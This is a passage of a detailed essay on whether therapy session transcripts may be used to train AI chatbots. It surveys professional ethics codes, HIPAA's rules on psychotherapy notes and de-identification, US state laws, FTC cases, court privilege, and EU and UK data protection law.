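The strictest rules come from outside the United States. Since 1 November 2026, the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy's *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions 2026* (2026) has required members to obtain informed consent before putting any client's personal data into an AI tool. Members must also understand how the tool handles and stores data, and be open with clients about its risks. This duty begins when the therapist starts recording, so de-identifying the transcript afterwards doesn't remove it. The Australian Psychological Society goes further. It requires explicit consent for each tool and each use of the data, and considers a general statement about AI insufficient. It also tells psychologists to prevent data from being used for training.

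American codes are older. The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) covers recording and the use of confidential information, but it predates AI note-takers, and a task force was still revising it in August 2026. The American Counseling Association is replacing its 2014 code, and NBCC (2026), which certifies counsellors, reports that reviewers identified AI as a gap. Only 80 people had engaged with the new draft by the time of the association's conference, according to PCA's *Provide your Feedback on the New Ethics Code by 4/24!* (2026).

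All these codes bind practitioners. A British counsellor who uploads a session without asking the client risks losing her registration, but software companies aren't registered, so they don't face that penalty.

### The case for using sessions anyway

The best argument for reusing transcripts is that it could help people who have no therapist. I. Glenn Cohen, a bioethicist at Harvard Law School, told WHYY that waiting lists and costs are extremely high even in America, and worse in poorer countries. If models trained on sessions could help some of those people, each client would be giving up little, a transcript without her name on it, for a large benefit to strangers.

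The fullest defence of reuse without explicit consent is *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, by danah boyd (2022), a technology scholar and founding board member of the helpline. She accepts that "A ToS is not consent" and that nobody in crisis reads one. She nevertheless concluded that it would have been unethical not to use texters' conversations to train counsellors, because the next person to text would get worse help. She reached the same conclusion about triage, because software that has learned from past conversations can move the people in most danger to the front of the queue when messages outnumber counsellors. Stopping to explain all this to someone about to overdose would not help them.

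Research can benefit too. Malgaroli and colleagues found that health workers who wrote more about working on hospital units were more likely to have moderate to severe symptoms, which is useful for planning support for them. Eysenbach (2025) points out in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* that ethics boards routinely waive consent for studies of de-identified data. He also reports the argument that people who use free services accept data mining in exchange, though that hardly applies to clients who pay for therapy.

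These are good arguments for a helpline that learns from its own conversations. They get weaker as the use moves further from the person who sent the message, and they set no obvious limit on that use. Boyd's reasoning about helping the next person led her to support using the conversations to train counsellors, then sharing them with outside researchers, and then to vote for Loris, which she hoped would spread the helpline's skills more widely. She now says she would vote against it. EPIC (2022), a US privacy group, had supported academic research on the helpline's data but held that commercial use crossed an ethical line, no matter how well the messages were anonymised.

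A therapy company also doesn't have the helpline's excuse for not asking, because its clients stay for weeks or months and fill in questionnaires along the way. Once they were feeling better, it could send a separate message asking to use their transcripts for training, describe the product in a sentence, and make clear that their care didn't depend on the answer. Refusals make the data less representative, but that is a poor reason not to ask, and the company should report who refused. Eysenbach also recommends an independent ethics board, and cites guidelines that call for openness about data use, a way to withdraw data and a fair sharing of the benefits. Clients would have to withdraw their data early, because removing one person's data from a trained model is difficult.

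We don't know from surveys how many clients would let a company train a chatbot on their sessions. Eysenbach cites research showing that people distrust commercial uses of health data more than research uses, so we can't assume that clients willing to help a university would also help a company. Two US polls reported by Michigan Public are less relevant. YouGov found that about 11% of Americans were open to using AI for mental health care, and KFF, a health research organisation, found that about 77% worried about how AI systems would store and use their health information. Talkspace could ask its own clients within a week whether they would let a company train a chatbot on their sessions.

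The evidence on whether recording changes what clients disclose is mostly therapists' opinion. Marisa Cohen, a couples and sex therapist in New York, believes that clients subtly alter what they say when they sense something else listening, and Ilana Marcucci-Morris at Kaiser agrees. Kym Tolson, a therapist who uses an AI note-taker and consults for the company that makes it, discusses recording with clients beforehand and is comfortable with it. A clinic could test this by comparing what the same clients disclose in recorded and unrecorded sessions, with their agreement. If clients do hold back when recorded, the training data would contain even fewer of the difficult conversations that refusals already make scarce.

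## When does US health privacy law allow training on session records?

Reusing a client's sessions can be legal even if she objects. The main US law on medical confidentiality is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the Privacy Rule under this law, and the department's Office for Civil Rights enforces it. Broadly, the rule makes it hard for a company to train a new product on transcripts that identify clients, but fairly easy to train one on transcripts that don't.

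### Who holds the record?

Under 45 CFR 160.103, HIPAA applies to covered entities and their business associates. Covered entities are health plans, claims clearinghouses, and providers who send health information electronically for standard transactions such as insurance claims. Most therapists who take insurance are covered entities, but one who takes only cash and never files an electronic claim may not be. A business associate is a company that handles identifiable health information on a covered entity's behalf, such as the maker of a note-taking tool.

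HIPAA doesn't restrict most other people who might hold a transcript. If a client records her own session and sells the recording to an anonymous buyer, neither of them violates HIPAA. She can also paste the transcript into a general chatbot, but her therapist can't safely do the same. The law firm Holland & Hart explains in *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026) that consumer versions of chatbots typically come without the contract HIPAA requires, so a single prompt containing a client's details can be an unlawful disclosure. Fines can reach $50,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation.

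A new HHS rule will soon make it easier for clients to move their records to apps that HIPAA doesn't cover. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that the rule defines a "personal health application" as a consumer app that no covered entity or business associate manages, and provides for free transfers of electronic records to such apps. HHS scheduled the rule for publication on 19 November 2026. It takes effect 60 days after publication, and covered entities then have another 180 days to comply. Once a record reaches such an app, HIPAA no longer controls whether the app's owner trains a model on it.

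HIPAA can apply to some of a company's records but not others. Talkspace's therapists treat insured clients, so HIPAA almost certainly applies to those sessions. It may not apply to conversations with the company's chatbot, Tee, which Talkspace doesn't present as a clinician.

### Does the record identify the client?

HIPAA protects individually identifiable information about a person's health, care or payment for care, which the regulations call protected health information. A transcript in a therapist's files qualifies even if nobody says the client's name, because the file is linked to the client's account. Under section 164.502(f), the protection lasts for 50 years after the client's death, so a clinic can't assume it may train on old session tapes without restriction.

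HIPAA does not protect information that a covered entity has properly de-identified. To de-identify it, the entity must either remove eighteen listed identifiers (Safe Harbor) or have an expert find that the risk of identification is very small (Expert Determination).

### What is the record for?

Section 164.506 lets a covered entity use identifiable records for its own treatment, payment and "health care operations" without asking the client. Training a chatbot for future users is neither treatment of the client nor payment for her care, so a company would have to argue that it counts as health care operations.

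The long list of health care operations in eCFR's *Definitions* includes quality improvement, reviews of clinicians' performance, and business planning and development. A clinic has a good case that reading transcripts to check whether its note-drafting software misses suicide risk counts as health care operations. It probably also has a good case for adjusting the software for its own therapists.

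A clinic that fine-tunes a chatbot to sell to the public has a much weaker case for treating the training as part of its health care operations. Operations must relate to the organisation's work as a provider, and the examples of business development are administrative, such as cost management and payment methods. I don't think a company that offers both therapy and a chatbot can convincingly call the chatbot another way of serving its clients when most of the chatbot's users will never be clients. Quality improvement doesn't help much either, because it excludes studies whose primary purpose is generalisable knowledge. Another law firm, Foley & Lardner, advises in *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care* that model training needs the patient's authorisation unless there is a strong case that it is part of the provider's operations.

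Even a use that qualifies as health care operations must meet the "minimum necessary" standard in section 164.502(b), which requires the provider to make reasonable efforts to use no more identifiable information than is necessary for the purpose. A team testing whether software labels speakers correctly might need a few hundred short passages, but would struggle to justify using several years of complete sessions.

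A vendor has less freedom than the provider it works for. Section 164.502(a)(3) of the HHS rule lets a vendor, or "business associate", use records only as its contract or the law allows. The contract generally can't permit anything the therapist couldn't do herself, but section 164.504(e) has two exceptions that a vendor might try to use for training. One covers the vendor's "proper management and administration". This more plausibly means running the business than building products, because otherwise the limits on vendors would restrict very little. The other covers "data aggregation", which means combining records from several providers for analyses related to those providers' operations. A vendor could use this exception to compare drop-out rates across fifty clinics. It could argue that training a note-drafting model for all fifty also qualifies, but training a chatbot for the public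 doesn't qualify.

### What a valid authorisation contains

When no exception applies, the provider needs the client's written authorisation. Under section 164.508(c) in the eCFR, the form must be in plain language and describe the information "in a specific and meaningful fashion". It must state who will disclose the information, who will receive it, each purpose, and an expiry date or event. It must also explain how to revoke permission and warn that the recipient may pass the information on. The client signs and dates the form and gets a copy.

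The provider generally can't refuse to treat a client who won't sign the authorisation, and can't combine it with another document. Both rules have exceptions for research. Electronic signatures can be valid, but a client who has to click "Create account" and accept the terms of service to get therapy hasn't given a HIPAA authorisation to train a chatbot.

Authorisation comes much closer to informed consent than the user agreements that companies rely on, but it is weaker on withdrawal. A client can revoke her authorisation in writing at any time, except to the extent that the provider has already acted on it. If a developer has finished training on her sessions, revocation probably stops later uses but doesn't oblige anyone to retrain the model.

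### Research and sale

Researchers can sometimes use session records without the client's signed authorisation. Section 164.512(i), in eCFR's *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree*, lets an institutional review board or a privacy board waive authorisation, regardless of who funds the research. The board must find that the risk to privacy is minimal, which requires written assurances against reuse and plans to protect and destroy the identifiers. It must also find that the researchers couldn't practicably do the work without the waiver, or without identifiable information.

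A therapy platform would struggle to meet those last two conditions. If it sends its clients regular questionnaires, it would be hard to argue that it has no practical way to ask their permission. And if de-identified transcripts would train the model just as well, the researchers don't need identifiable ones. A waiver makes more sense for a university studying recordings from the 1990s of clients it can't trace. The work must also be research, which the regulations define as systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A published experiment on how transcripts change a model's replies fits that definition better than developing a private product does.

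Under section 164.502(a)(5)(ii), a covered entity or business associate that sells identifiable records needs the client's authorisation, which must state that it is being paid. The payment can be direct or indirect, so a discount on software in return for transcripts might count. A provider can supply records for research without triggering this rule if it charges only the cost of preparing and sending them, but the research still needs an authorisation, a waiver or another legal basis.

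The ban also has an exception for the sale or merger of a covered entity, so a hospital operator can buy a therapy company and its records without asking each client. The new owner still has to follow HIPAA when it uses the records.

### Is a transcript a psychotherapy note?

The rules above apply to ordinary health records. Psychotherapy notes have stronger protection under section 164.508(a)(2), which requires authorisation for almost any use or disclosure. The therapist who wrote the notes can use them for treatment, and her organisation can use them in its own training programmes or to defend itself if the client sues. There are a few other exceptions, such as for legal requirements and serious threats to safety, but no general exception for operations. The HHS Office for Civil Rights explains in *Does the HIPAA Privacy Rule permit a covered entity to disclose psychotherapy* (2008) that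 even sending the notes to another provider for the client's treatment usually requires authorisation.

Whether the law allows training on a machine-made transcript therefore depends largely on whether the transcript counts as psychotherapy notes. Section 164.501 limits that term to notes that a mental health professional has "recorded (in any medium)" about a counselling session and keeps "separated from the rest of the individual's medical record".

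There is a reasonable argument that a transcript fits the definition of psychotherapy notes. It documents the conversation in full, and "in any medium" seems broad enough to cover audio or software. A therapist who switches on a recorder could be said to have recorded the session herself, as if she had dictated notes into a machine. In its commentary on the original rule, reproduced in the law firm Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, HHS says the notes need no particular format. HHS also describes them as containing details of the conversation that are unsuitable for the medical record, and a full transcript contains many such details.

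But the same commentary gives more support to the view that transcripts don't qualify for the protection given to psychotherapy notes. HHS based that protection partly on the notes' sensitivity and partly on their being the therapist's personal notes, meant to jog her memory and of little use to anyone else. Developers want transcripts because they are useful to other people, and a transcript contains none of the therapist's private impressions unless she said them aloud. HHS also said that notes a therapist routinely shares don't qualify, because she must create and keep them for her own use.

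I think this makes the usual AI note-taker's transcript a poor candidate. The vendor's software produces it, the vendor stores it, and its main purpose is to generate an entry for the medical record. A transcript that a therapist makes on her own computer, keeps in a separate folder and shows to nobody is a much better candidate. A message log from text therapy is a worse one, because the messages are the session itself rather than notes about it.

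The Office for Civil Rights does not appear to have published a position on machine-generated transcripts, so the point is unsettled. Its 2008 answer concerns the electronic exchange of notes and does not mention transcripts.

A transcript kept in the main medical record isn't a psychotherapy note, whatever its contents, so the provider can use it for health care operations without the client's authorisation. Talkspace's consent form places its transcripts in that record. According to HHS's commentary, the protection for a private note doesn't extend to the same information stored elsewhere. A therapist's brief private note about a client's affair can therefore have much stronger protection than a transcript containing the client's full account of it.

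Clients have no right to see a transcript that is treated as a psychotherapy note, though they have a right to see the other records providers use to make decisions about them. The new rule cuts the usual deadline for providing access to those records from 30 days to 15. A client who wants to check whether the software misheard her may be better off with the transcript in her main record, but one who wants to keep it out of a training set may prefer to have it treated as a psychotherapy note.

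### Could the training exception cover a model?

The wording of the exception for training programmes is attractive to AI developers because they also train models, and one of their methods is called supervised fine-tuning. The exception covers programmes in which "students, trainees, or practitioners in mental health learn under supervision" to improve their counselling skills.

Training a language model resembles this kind of training only loosely. A model isn't a student, trainee or practitioner in mental health, and in machine learning "supervised" means that the training examples come with target answers. A supervisor can also tell a human trainee not to repeat a story. The exception covers only the provider's own programmes, so an outside developer couldn't rely on it even if a model counted as a trainee.

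The definition of health care operations also suggests that the exception for psychotherapy notes doesn't cover AI training. That definition includes the supervised training of clinicians and, separately, the "training of non-health care professionals". The exception repeats the language about clinicians but leaves out the second category. Since HHS didn't extend the exception to training staff such as a clinic's receptionist, it is hard to read it as covering the training of software.

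A clinic might have a better argument if it used its notes to build a simulated client for its own students to practise on. The learners would then be supervised human trainees, as the exception requires. The clinic would still have to keep the simulator inside its own programme, and selling it to other clinics later would again raise the question of whether the exception applies.

### Does removing the names require permission?

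HIPAA doesn't apply to properly de-identified information, but a vendor may still need authorisation to de-identify psychotherapy notes. Section 164.502(d)(1) describes processing identifiable information to de-identify it as a "use" of protected health information. Section 164.508(a)(2) requires authorisation for "any use" of psychotherapy notes, and its exceptions don't include de-identification.

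The usual permission to de-identify records is also hard to rely on for psychotherapy notes. The regulations count de-identification as a health care operation, but the permission for such operations in section 164.506 excludes uses that need authorisation under the psychotherapy notes rule. That rule applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the Privacy Rule, apart from some transition provisions. On a plain reading, a provider therefore needs the client's signed authorisation before de-identifying a psychotherapy note for a training set.

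I think the plain reading, that de-identifying psychotherapy notes requires authorisation, is the stronger one, because the "notwithstanding" clause is there to settle conflicts between provisions. The argument against it is that section 164.502(d)(1) separately permits de-identifying protected health information and makes no exception for psychotherapy notes. It also seems odd to forbid de-identification for the most sensitive records when it is supposed to protect clients. A cautious vendor would get authorisation or not use the notes.

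It is also unclear whether the research waiver covers psychotherapy notes. The exceptions for these notes don't mention the waiver, which suggests that a board can't waive the client's authorisation. But the waiver provision refers to the authorisation "required by § 164.508", and the psychotherapy notes rule is part of that section. The provisions conflict more directly here, because the waiver removes the requirement that the notes rule imposes.

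### How ordinary transcripts leave HIPAA

De-identification is the easiest legal route to training on a transcript that isn't a psychotherapy note. Section 164.502(d)(1) lets a provider de-identify the transcript, or give it to a business associate to de-identify, even if the provider will never use the de-identified version and only the business associate benefits.

The vendor needs the provider's permission to de-identify transcripts, though, because it may use identifiable transcripts only as its contract allows, and de-identifying them counts as a use. A contract that covers only transcription and note drafting doesn't give the vendor a right to build a de-identified collection for itself. Foley & Lardner point out that a vendor hired only to remove identifiers also needs a business associate contract.

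If the contract permits de-identification and the vendor does it properly, HIPAA no longer covers the resulting transcripts, so its ban on sale, minimum necessary standard and authorisation requirement no longer apply. The therapist can therefore allow training on the transcripts by signing a software contract, though many clients would assume this required their own signature. Foley & Lardner warn, however, that vendors often fail to follow either approved de-identification method strictly. Transcripts that fail the standard are still protected health information, even if the vendor calls them anonymous.

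HHS has separately proposed stronger security rules that would explicitly cover electronic health information in AI training data. *Where to get reliable information on AI and HIPAA*, a blog post from the email security vendor Paubox, reports that the proposal wasn't final in mid-2026 and that more than 100 hospital and provider groups wanted HHS to withdraw it. The proposal concerns how organisations protect such data, so it wouldn't by itself give clients a say over training.

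### One therapist, one vendor and one developer

Suppose a therapist in solo practice bills insurers electronically and pays a vendor to transcribe her sessions and draft her notes. She is a covered entity and the vendor is her business associate. With a proper contract, the vendor can do this work without a HIPAA authorisation from her clients. State law and professional ethics may still require her to ask their permission before she records.

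A developer then offers the vendor $20 for each transcript, names included, to fine-tune a supportive chatbot. The vendor would need a signed authorisation from every client whose transcript it sold, and each form would have to disclose the payment. The therapist couldn't agree on her clients' behalf or make their therapy depend on signing.

The vendor next considers training its own note-drafting model on the identifiable transcripts. The contract would have to allow this, and the vendor would need a good argument that the training served the therapist's operations. That argument is plausible if the vendor is correcting errors in her notes. It is weaker if the vendor mainly wants a better product for thousands of other practices, and it fails if the vendor wants to launch a chatbot.

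If the vendor's contract with the therapist doesn't allow it to de-identify the transcripts, the vendor must stop or renegotiate. If the contract lets it de-identify client data and use the result for any lawful purpose, the vendor can strip the identifiers by an approved method and sell the transcripts to the developer for the same $20. HIPAA doesn't require anyone to tell the clients or pay the therapist. If she cancels her subscription, the vendor must return or destroy the identifiable transcripts where feasible, but it can keep the de-identified ones.

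The therapist might object that the transcripts were psychotherapy notes, so the vendor needed her clients' authorisation before de-identifying them. She would have a serious argument if she had kept the transcripts separate from the medical record for her own use. But the vendor held them and used them to write that record, so she would probably lose.

The developer is neither a covered entity nor a business associate. If one of its engineers recognised a client from the details of her divorce, HIPAA would give her little protection against the developer, because HIPAA's limits on using re-identified information apply to covered entities.

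## Which other laws protect what is said in therapy?

Other laws also protect the client in that example, but how much depends on where she lives, what she was in treatment for and what the company promised her. The United States has supplemented HIPAA piecemeal, with a federal rule for addiction treatment, consumer protection orders, state statutes and a rule of evidence. The European Union generally bans processing health data, with listed exceptions.

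### Addiction treatment records

The federal regulation 42 CFR Part 2 covers federally assisted programmes that treat substance use disorders. Unlike an ordinary clinic, a Part 2 programme generally needs the patient's written consent even to share records for treatment. Since 2024, however, a single consent can cover all future sharing for treatment, payment and health care operations. An outside provider that receives the records this way can mostly handle them under HIPAA, so a patient who signs the general form at intake gives up much of the extra protection.

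The law firm Mintz (2026) reports that programmes have had to comply with the revised rule since 16 February 2026, and that the government announced a new enforcement programme a few days earlier.

The revision also created a category of "SUD counseling notes", the substance use disorder (SUD) counterpart of HIPAA's psychotherapy notes. Manatt's *Time to Update Your Notice of Privacy Practices* explains that a programme can't disclose these notes under its standard consent form and needs a separate one. The programme can't require a patient to sign that form, according to the American Society of Addiction Medicine (2026). An AI note-taker's transcript also seems unlikely to qualify as SUD counseling notes.

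Part 2 gives the strongest protection in court. The Center for Health Care Strategies notes that nobody may use the records it covers in civil or criminal proceedings without the patient's consent or a court order. Part 2 restricts training much less, because it protects only information that would identify someone as having a substance use disorder, and so doesn't cover a properly de-identified transcript.

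### What companies promised

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, whether or not HIPAA covers them. It has brought cases against two online mental health companies, BetterHelp and Cerebral.

The FTC alleged that BetterHelp promised to keep clients' health information private, then gave their email addresses and intake questionnaire answers to Facebook, Snapchat and other advertising companies. Under the final order of July 2023, BetterHelp paid $7.8 million and may not share health data for advertising. It also needs people's express consent before giving their personal information to certain third parties for any purpose.

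In 2024 the FTC accused Cerebral of sending data on nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn and TikTok through tracking tools on its website and apps. Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million. It must also delete most data that it doesn't need for treatment, payment or health care operations, unless the client consents to its keeping them. The deletion requirement binds only Cerebral, but it would make it hard for the company to stockpile identifiable transcripts for a future chatbot.

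Neither case was about training a model. But the FTC warned in February 2024 that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to quietly change its terms so it can train AI on data it already holds. A company may also have to delete the model. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers settled a case over children's data by agreeing to delete the algorithms it had built with that data.

Under this kind of consumer protection law, a therapy company that made no promises about privacy is in a better position than one that promised too much, so companies mostly benefit from keeping their privacy policies vague.

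### State laws

Washington's My Health My Data Act has applied to most businesses since 31 March 2024 and to small ones since 30 June 2024. Lawmakers wrote it for health data that HIPAA doesn't cover, such as conversations with a wellness chatbot. A company needs consent to collect or use the data for anything beyond the service the person asked for, and separate consent to share them. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. Consumers can sue over violations under the state's consumer protection law, whereas HIPAA gives them no right to sue.

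So a company that wants to train its next model on a Washington user's chats with its current one probably has to ask the user's permission. But the Act exempts records that HIPAA already covers and patient records that a provider has de-identified by HIPAA's methods. It therefore restricts the use of what someone tells a chatbot more than the use of their de-identified therapy transcript.

California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act is closer to HIPAA but stricter in places. A provider needs the patient's express authorisation or a listed exception to use identifiable medical information for a purpose that isn't necessary to the patient's care. Since 2023, many mental health apps have counted as providers. According to CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026), anyone who requests outpatient psychotherapy records must also tell the patient and the provider in writing the specific uses they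 plan for the information and how long they will keep it before destroying it. Committing to destroy the information would be awkward for a developer, because deleting a transcript doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

California law also partly closes the gap that left our client exposed to a curious engineer. Since 2021 the state's Civil Code has forbidden anyone to re-identify de-identified patient information, with a few exceptions, and contracts to sell or license such information must include the ban. The law would cover an engineer who tried to identify her, but perhaps not one who happened to recognise her story.

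Illinois was among the first states to regulate AI in therapy directly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025) took effect on 1 August 2025. If a session is recorded or transcribed, the therapist may use AI for tasks such as drafting notes only if she first tells the client in writing that she will use it and for what specific purpose, and the client consents in writing. Agreeing to broad terms of use that mention AI among unrelated matters, for example by clicking "Create account", does not count as consent. The client can revoke consent. Each violation of the Act can bring a penalty of up to $10,000.

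The Act has no clause on AI training. The therapist keeps "full responsibility" for the tool's data use, so she has good reason to read the vendor's contract. But the consent rule binds the therapist, not the vendor. It may also not cover text therapy, because a typed session is already in writing before anyone records or transcribes it.

Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) reports that five more states passed laws this year, mostly relying on their power to license therapists. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), which takes effect on 12 August 2026, comes closest to covering training. A therapist needs written consent before AI records or transcribes a session, and can't turn away a client who refuses. She must ask again if the purpose "materially changes". If a vendor started with note drafting and later wanted the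 recordings for a chatbot, a therapist who kept using the tool would have to ask her clients again. But the bill doesn't mention training either, and it again places the duty on the therapist. It allows therapists to help develop AI for research overseen by an ethics board, as long as nobody offers the system to consumers.

Two earlier versions of the Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026) included a similar rule, requiring consent before AI recorded identifiable sessions. Legislators dropped the rule from the final text, now *No. 156* (2026), and instead asked an advisory council to report by 15 January 2027 on how the state should regulate therapists' use of AI.

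Of the bills described here, only California's Senate Bill 903 passed a legislature this year with a clause on training, and that clause would have done little. It would have barred companies from training models on psychotherapy data "in a manner inconsistent with any applicable law". This forbids only what other laws already forbid, so a company with properly de-identified transcripts could still have trained on them. The bill's consent rules for recording were more substantial. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) supported the bill subject to amendments, but criticised it for allowing clients to consent verbally and for leaving unclear which board would police a company that wasn't posing as a particular kind of therapist. According to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), the Senate passed the final version 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1. The governor vetoed it on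 30 September.

The board had also received a few complaints about AI in the past year. One client had refused to let a therapist write notes with AI, and the therapist allegedly did it anyway. Another therapist had accidentally pasted a client's identifying details into an AI tool.

### When a court wants the transcript

The law of evidence also protects what is said in therapy. In 1991 Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, shot and killed a man, and afterwards had about fifty counselling sessions with a clinical social worker. The man's family sued and asked for the social worker's notes. Redmond and the social worker refused to hand them over, and the trial judge told the jury it could assume the notes would have hurt Redmond's case. The jury awarded the family $545,000.

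In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that federal courts can't force a licensed psychotherapist or her patient to disclose confidential communications made during diagnosis or treatment. It refused to let judges weigh the need for evidence against the patient's privacy case by case, because a client who can't predict the result won't speak freely. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that the privilege would sometimes produce injustice by keeping the truth from the court. States have their own versions of the privilege, which apply to most state-law claims.

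The psychotherapist–patient privilege belongs to the client, and she can lose it. Some federal courts hold that she waives it whenever she claims damages for emotional distress. Others find a waiver only if she does more, such as relying on the therapy itself as evidence.

When a client loses the privilege, the written record determines how much of the therapy is exposed. Redmond's opponents sought a social worker's notes, while Jennifer Kamrass's opponents obtained the whole conversation.

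Proof News reports that AdventHealth, a hospital company, ended Kamrass's job as a nurse practitioner in 2021, when she was nearly nine months pregnant. She started using Talkspace, which AdventHealth offered as a benefit, and wrote to her therapist about her marriage, money worries, self-esteem and the difficulty of finding another nursing job so close to giving birth. She then sued for pregnancy discrimination, and her therapist agreed to testify for her. AdventHealth's lawyers subpoenaed her Talkspace records and obtained a transcript of every word she had typed. "They turned around and used it against her," one of her lawyers said. AdventHealth argued that it had closed a facility for financial reasons, and the judge ruled in its favor, finding Kamrass's claim insufficiently supported, so the messages may not have decided the case.

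After publication, Talkspace's chief legal officer, John Reilly, replied that the company had not produced the transcripts. He said that Kamrass was the only person "who had access to and could disclose the records" when the subpoena arrived. Kamrass may well have handed them over herself, because people who sue usually have to produce relevant documents they can access, and she had probably waived the privilege by relying on her therapist's testimony. The claim that only she had access is harder to reconcile with Talkspace's own consent form, under which the company keeps a transcript in the client's medical record. Reilly may have meant that only she had the authority to release the transcripts.

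Either way, Talkspace's reply doesn't remove the problem, because if Kamrass had seen a therapist in an office, she could have produced at most a few pages of notes, and her therapist would have had to testify from memory. Nicole Alvarez, a policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, told The Markup that mental health records can also hurt people in custody disputes, immigration cases and applications for security clearance.

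Training on transcripts gives companies a reason to keep them for longer and in more places. The privilege doesn't restrict training, since it governs only what a court can compel. It may not protect the copies well either, because if a developer receives a subpoena for its training data, the clients won't know and can't object. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. Those were not therapy records, but the order shows that a court can compel a company to hand over records even after names have been removed.

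### The European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 9 bans organisations from processing data about a person's health unless one of ten exceptions applies, and they also need a general legal basis under Article 6. Three of the exceptions matter for transcripts.

Explicit consent is the clearest of the exceptions that allow health data to be used. The client has to agree to a specified purpose, and she must be able to withdraw her consent as easily as she gave it. The exception for health care covers treating her and running the service, but probably doesn't cover building a chatbot for other people. The exception for scientific research doesn't require her consent, but it must be based on EU or national law that includes safeguards, so the rules differ between countries. In Germany, a researcher can use health data without consent if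 the research interest substantially outweighs the client's. German therapists also risk prosecution if they reveal a client's secrets.

Commercial work can count as research, but product development doesn't qualify just because the developer calls it research. The developer would also need an exception for what the client says about her husband's drinking, because that is health data about him if anyone can identify him from the transcript.

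All this applies only to personal data. Under the GDPR, data are personal if someone can identify the person by means that are reasonably likely to be used, whereas HIPAA lists eighteen identifiers. A clinic might replace names with codes and keep the key, a process the GDPR calls pseudonymisation. Does a developer who receives only the coded transcripts hold personal data?

The EU's Court of Justice addressed this question in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed coded comments to the consultancy Deloitte and kept the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor found that the Board should have told the shareholders and creditors about Deloitte. A lower court annulled that decision, partly because the Supervisor hadn't examined whether Deloitte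 could identify anyone.

The Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment. It held that someone's opinions are information about that person, and that the agency had to judge its duty to inform people from its own position when it collected the comments. But it also held that coded data can be anonymous for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the people behind them.

For therapy, this means the clinic must treat the coded transcripts as personal data. It needs a legal basis for sharing them and has to tell clients who will receive them. The GDPR might not apply to the developer, but the developer would have to show that it couldn't identify the clients, and an hour of someone's life story contains many more clues to their identity than a shareholder's comment about a bank.

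The European Health Data Space, a regulation that entered into force on 26 March 2025, could open another route to using health records. Its rules on reusing them will apply to most types of data from 26 March 2029. Organisations will be able to apply to a national body for a permit to use records for research, which expressly includes training and testing algorithms and AI systems. The body will supply anonymised data, or pseudonymised data if the applicant shows that it needs them. Permit holders will work in a secure computing environment and may take out only non-personal results, which might exclude a model that has memorised parts of sessions.

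This system doesn't require the client's consent, but she can opt out at any time without giving a reason. Her opt-out doesn't affect permits already granted, and countries can override it for some public-interest purposes. The smallest practices don't have to supply data unless national law requires it, so many solo therapists' records will stay out. A full transcript also might not count as part of the health record, possibly depending on whether the clinic files it there.

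The European Commission also wants to change the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025 would write a version of the *SRB* reasoning into the definition of personal data, and would confirm that companies can often rely on their "legitimate interests" to develop AI. It would also add an exception for sensitive data that remain in a training set after the developer has tried to remove them. That exception suits a web crawl that contains some medical details, but I doubt it would help with therapy transcripts, which consist entirely of sensitive data. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the new definition. Developers can't rely on any of these changes until the European Parliament and the Council adopt them.

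### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's structure after Brexit, including the special rules for health data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 confirms that commercial work can count as scientific research. The Act's main data protection changes took effect on 5 February 2026.

Therapists in the UK also owe their clients a common law duty of confidentiality, which is separate from data protection law. A therapist can rely on a client's implied consent to share information for that client's care. Sharing it for other purposes normally requires explicit consent, a legal requirement or a strong public interest. In England and Wales, researchers can also apply for approval under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 to use confidential patient information when asking everyone for consent isn't practicable.

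The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave Google DeepMind records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that detects kidney injury. The National Data Guardian, who advises on patient confidentiality, concluded that implied consent did not cover this because testing an app was not direct care. In 2017 the data regulator found that the trust had broken data protection law. Training a chatbot for the public is further from a patient's care than testing an app that her own hospital might use.

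The duty of confidence may not protect anonymised records. In the *Source Informatics* case (1999), a company wanted to pay pharmacists for prescription data without patients' names, and the Court of Appeal held that this wouldn't breach confidence because the patients' privacy was not at risk. A therapy company would no doubt rely on that judgment, though a transcript contains much more personal detail than the drug and dose on a prescription, such as what the client said about their marriage.

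The table shows how each law applies to the same transcript. In this example, a clinic has removed the identifiers by one of HIPAA's approved methods, kept a key that links the transcript to the client, and given the text without the key to a developer who wants to fine-tune a commercial chatbot.

| Regime | May the developer train on it? | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Yes, though separately kept psychotherapy notes probably need the client's authorisation before de-identification | April 2003 for most providers |
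| 42 CFR Part 2 | Yes, if it no longer identifies anyone as a patient; separately kept counselling notes raise the same doubt | Revised rule: 16 February 2026 |
| FTC Act | Yes, unless this contradicts what the company told clients | Already applies |
| Washington | Yes, because the Act exempts patient records de-identified under HIPAA | 31 March 2024; small businesses 30 June 2024 |
| California | Yes, but the developer may not re-identify anyone and a sale or licence must say so | Re-identification rules: 2021 |
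| Illinois | No rule on training; the therapist needed written consent to use AI on the recorded session | 1 August 2025 |
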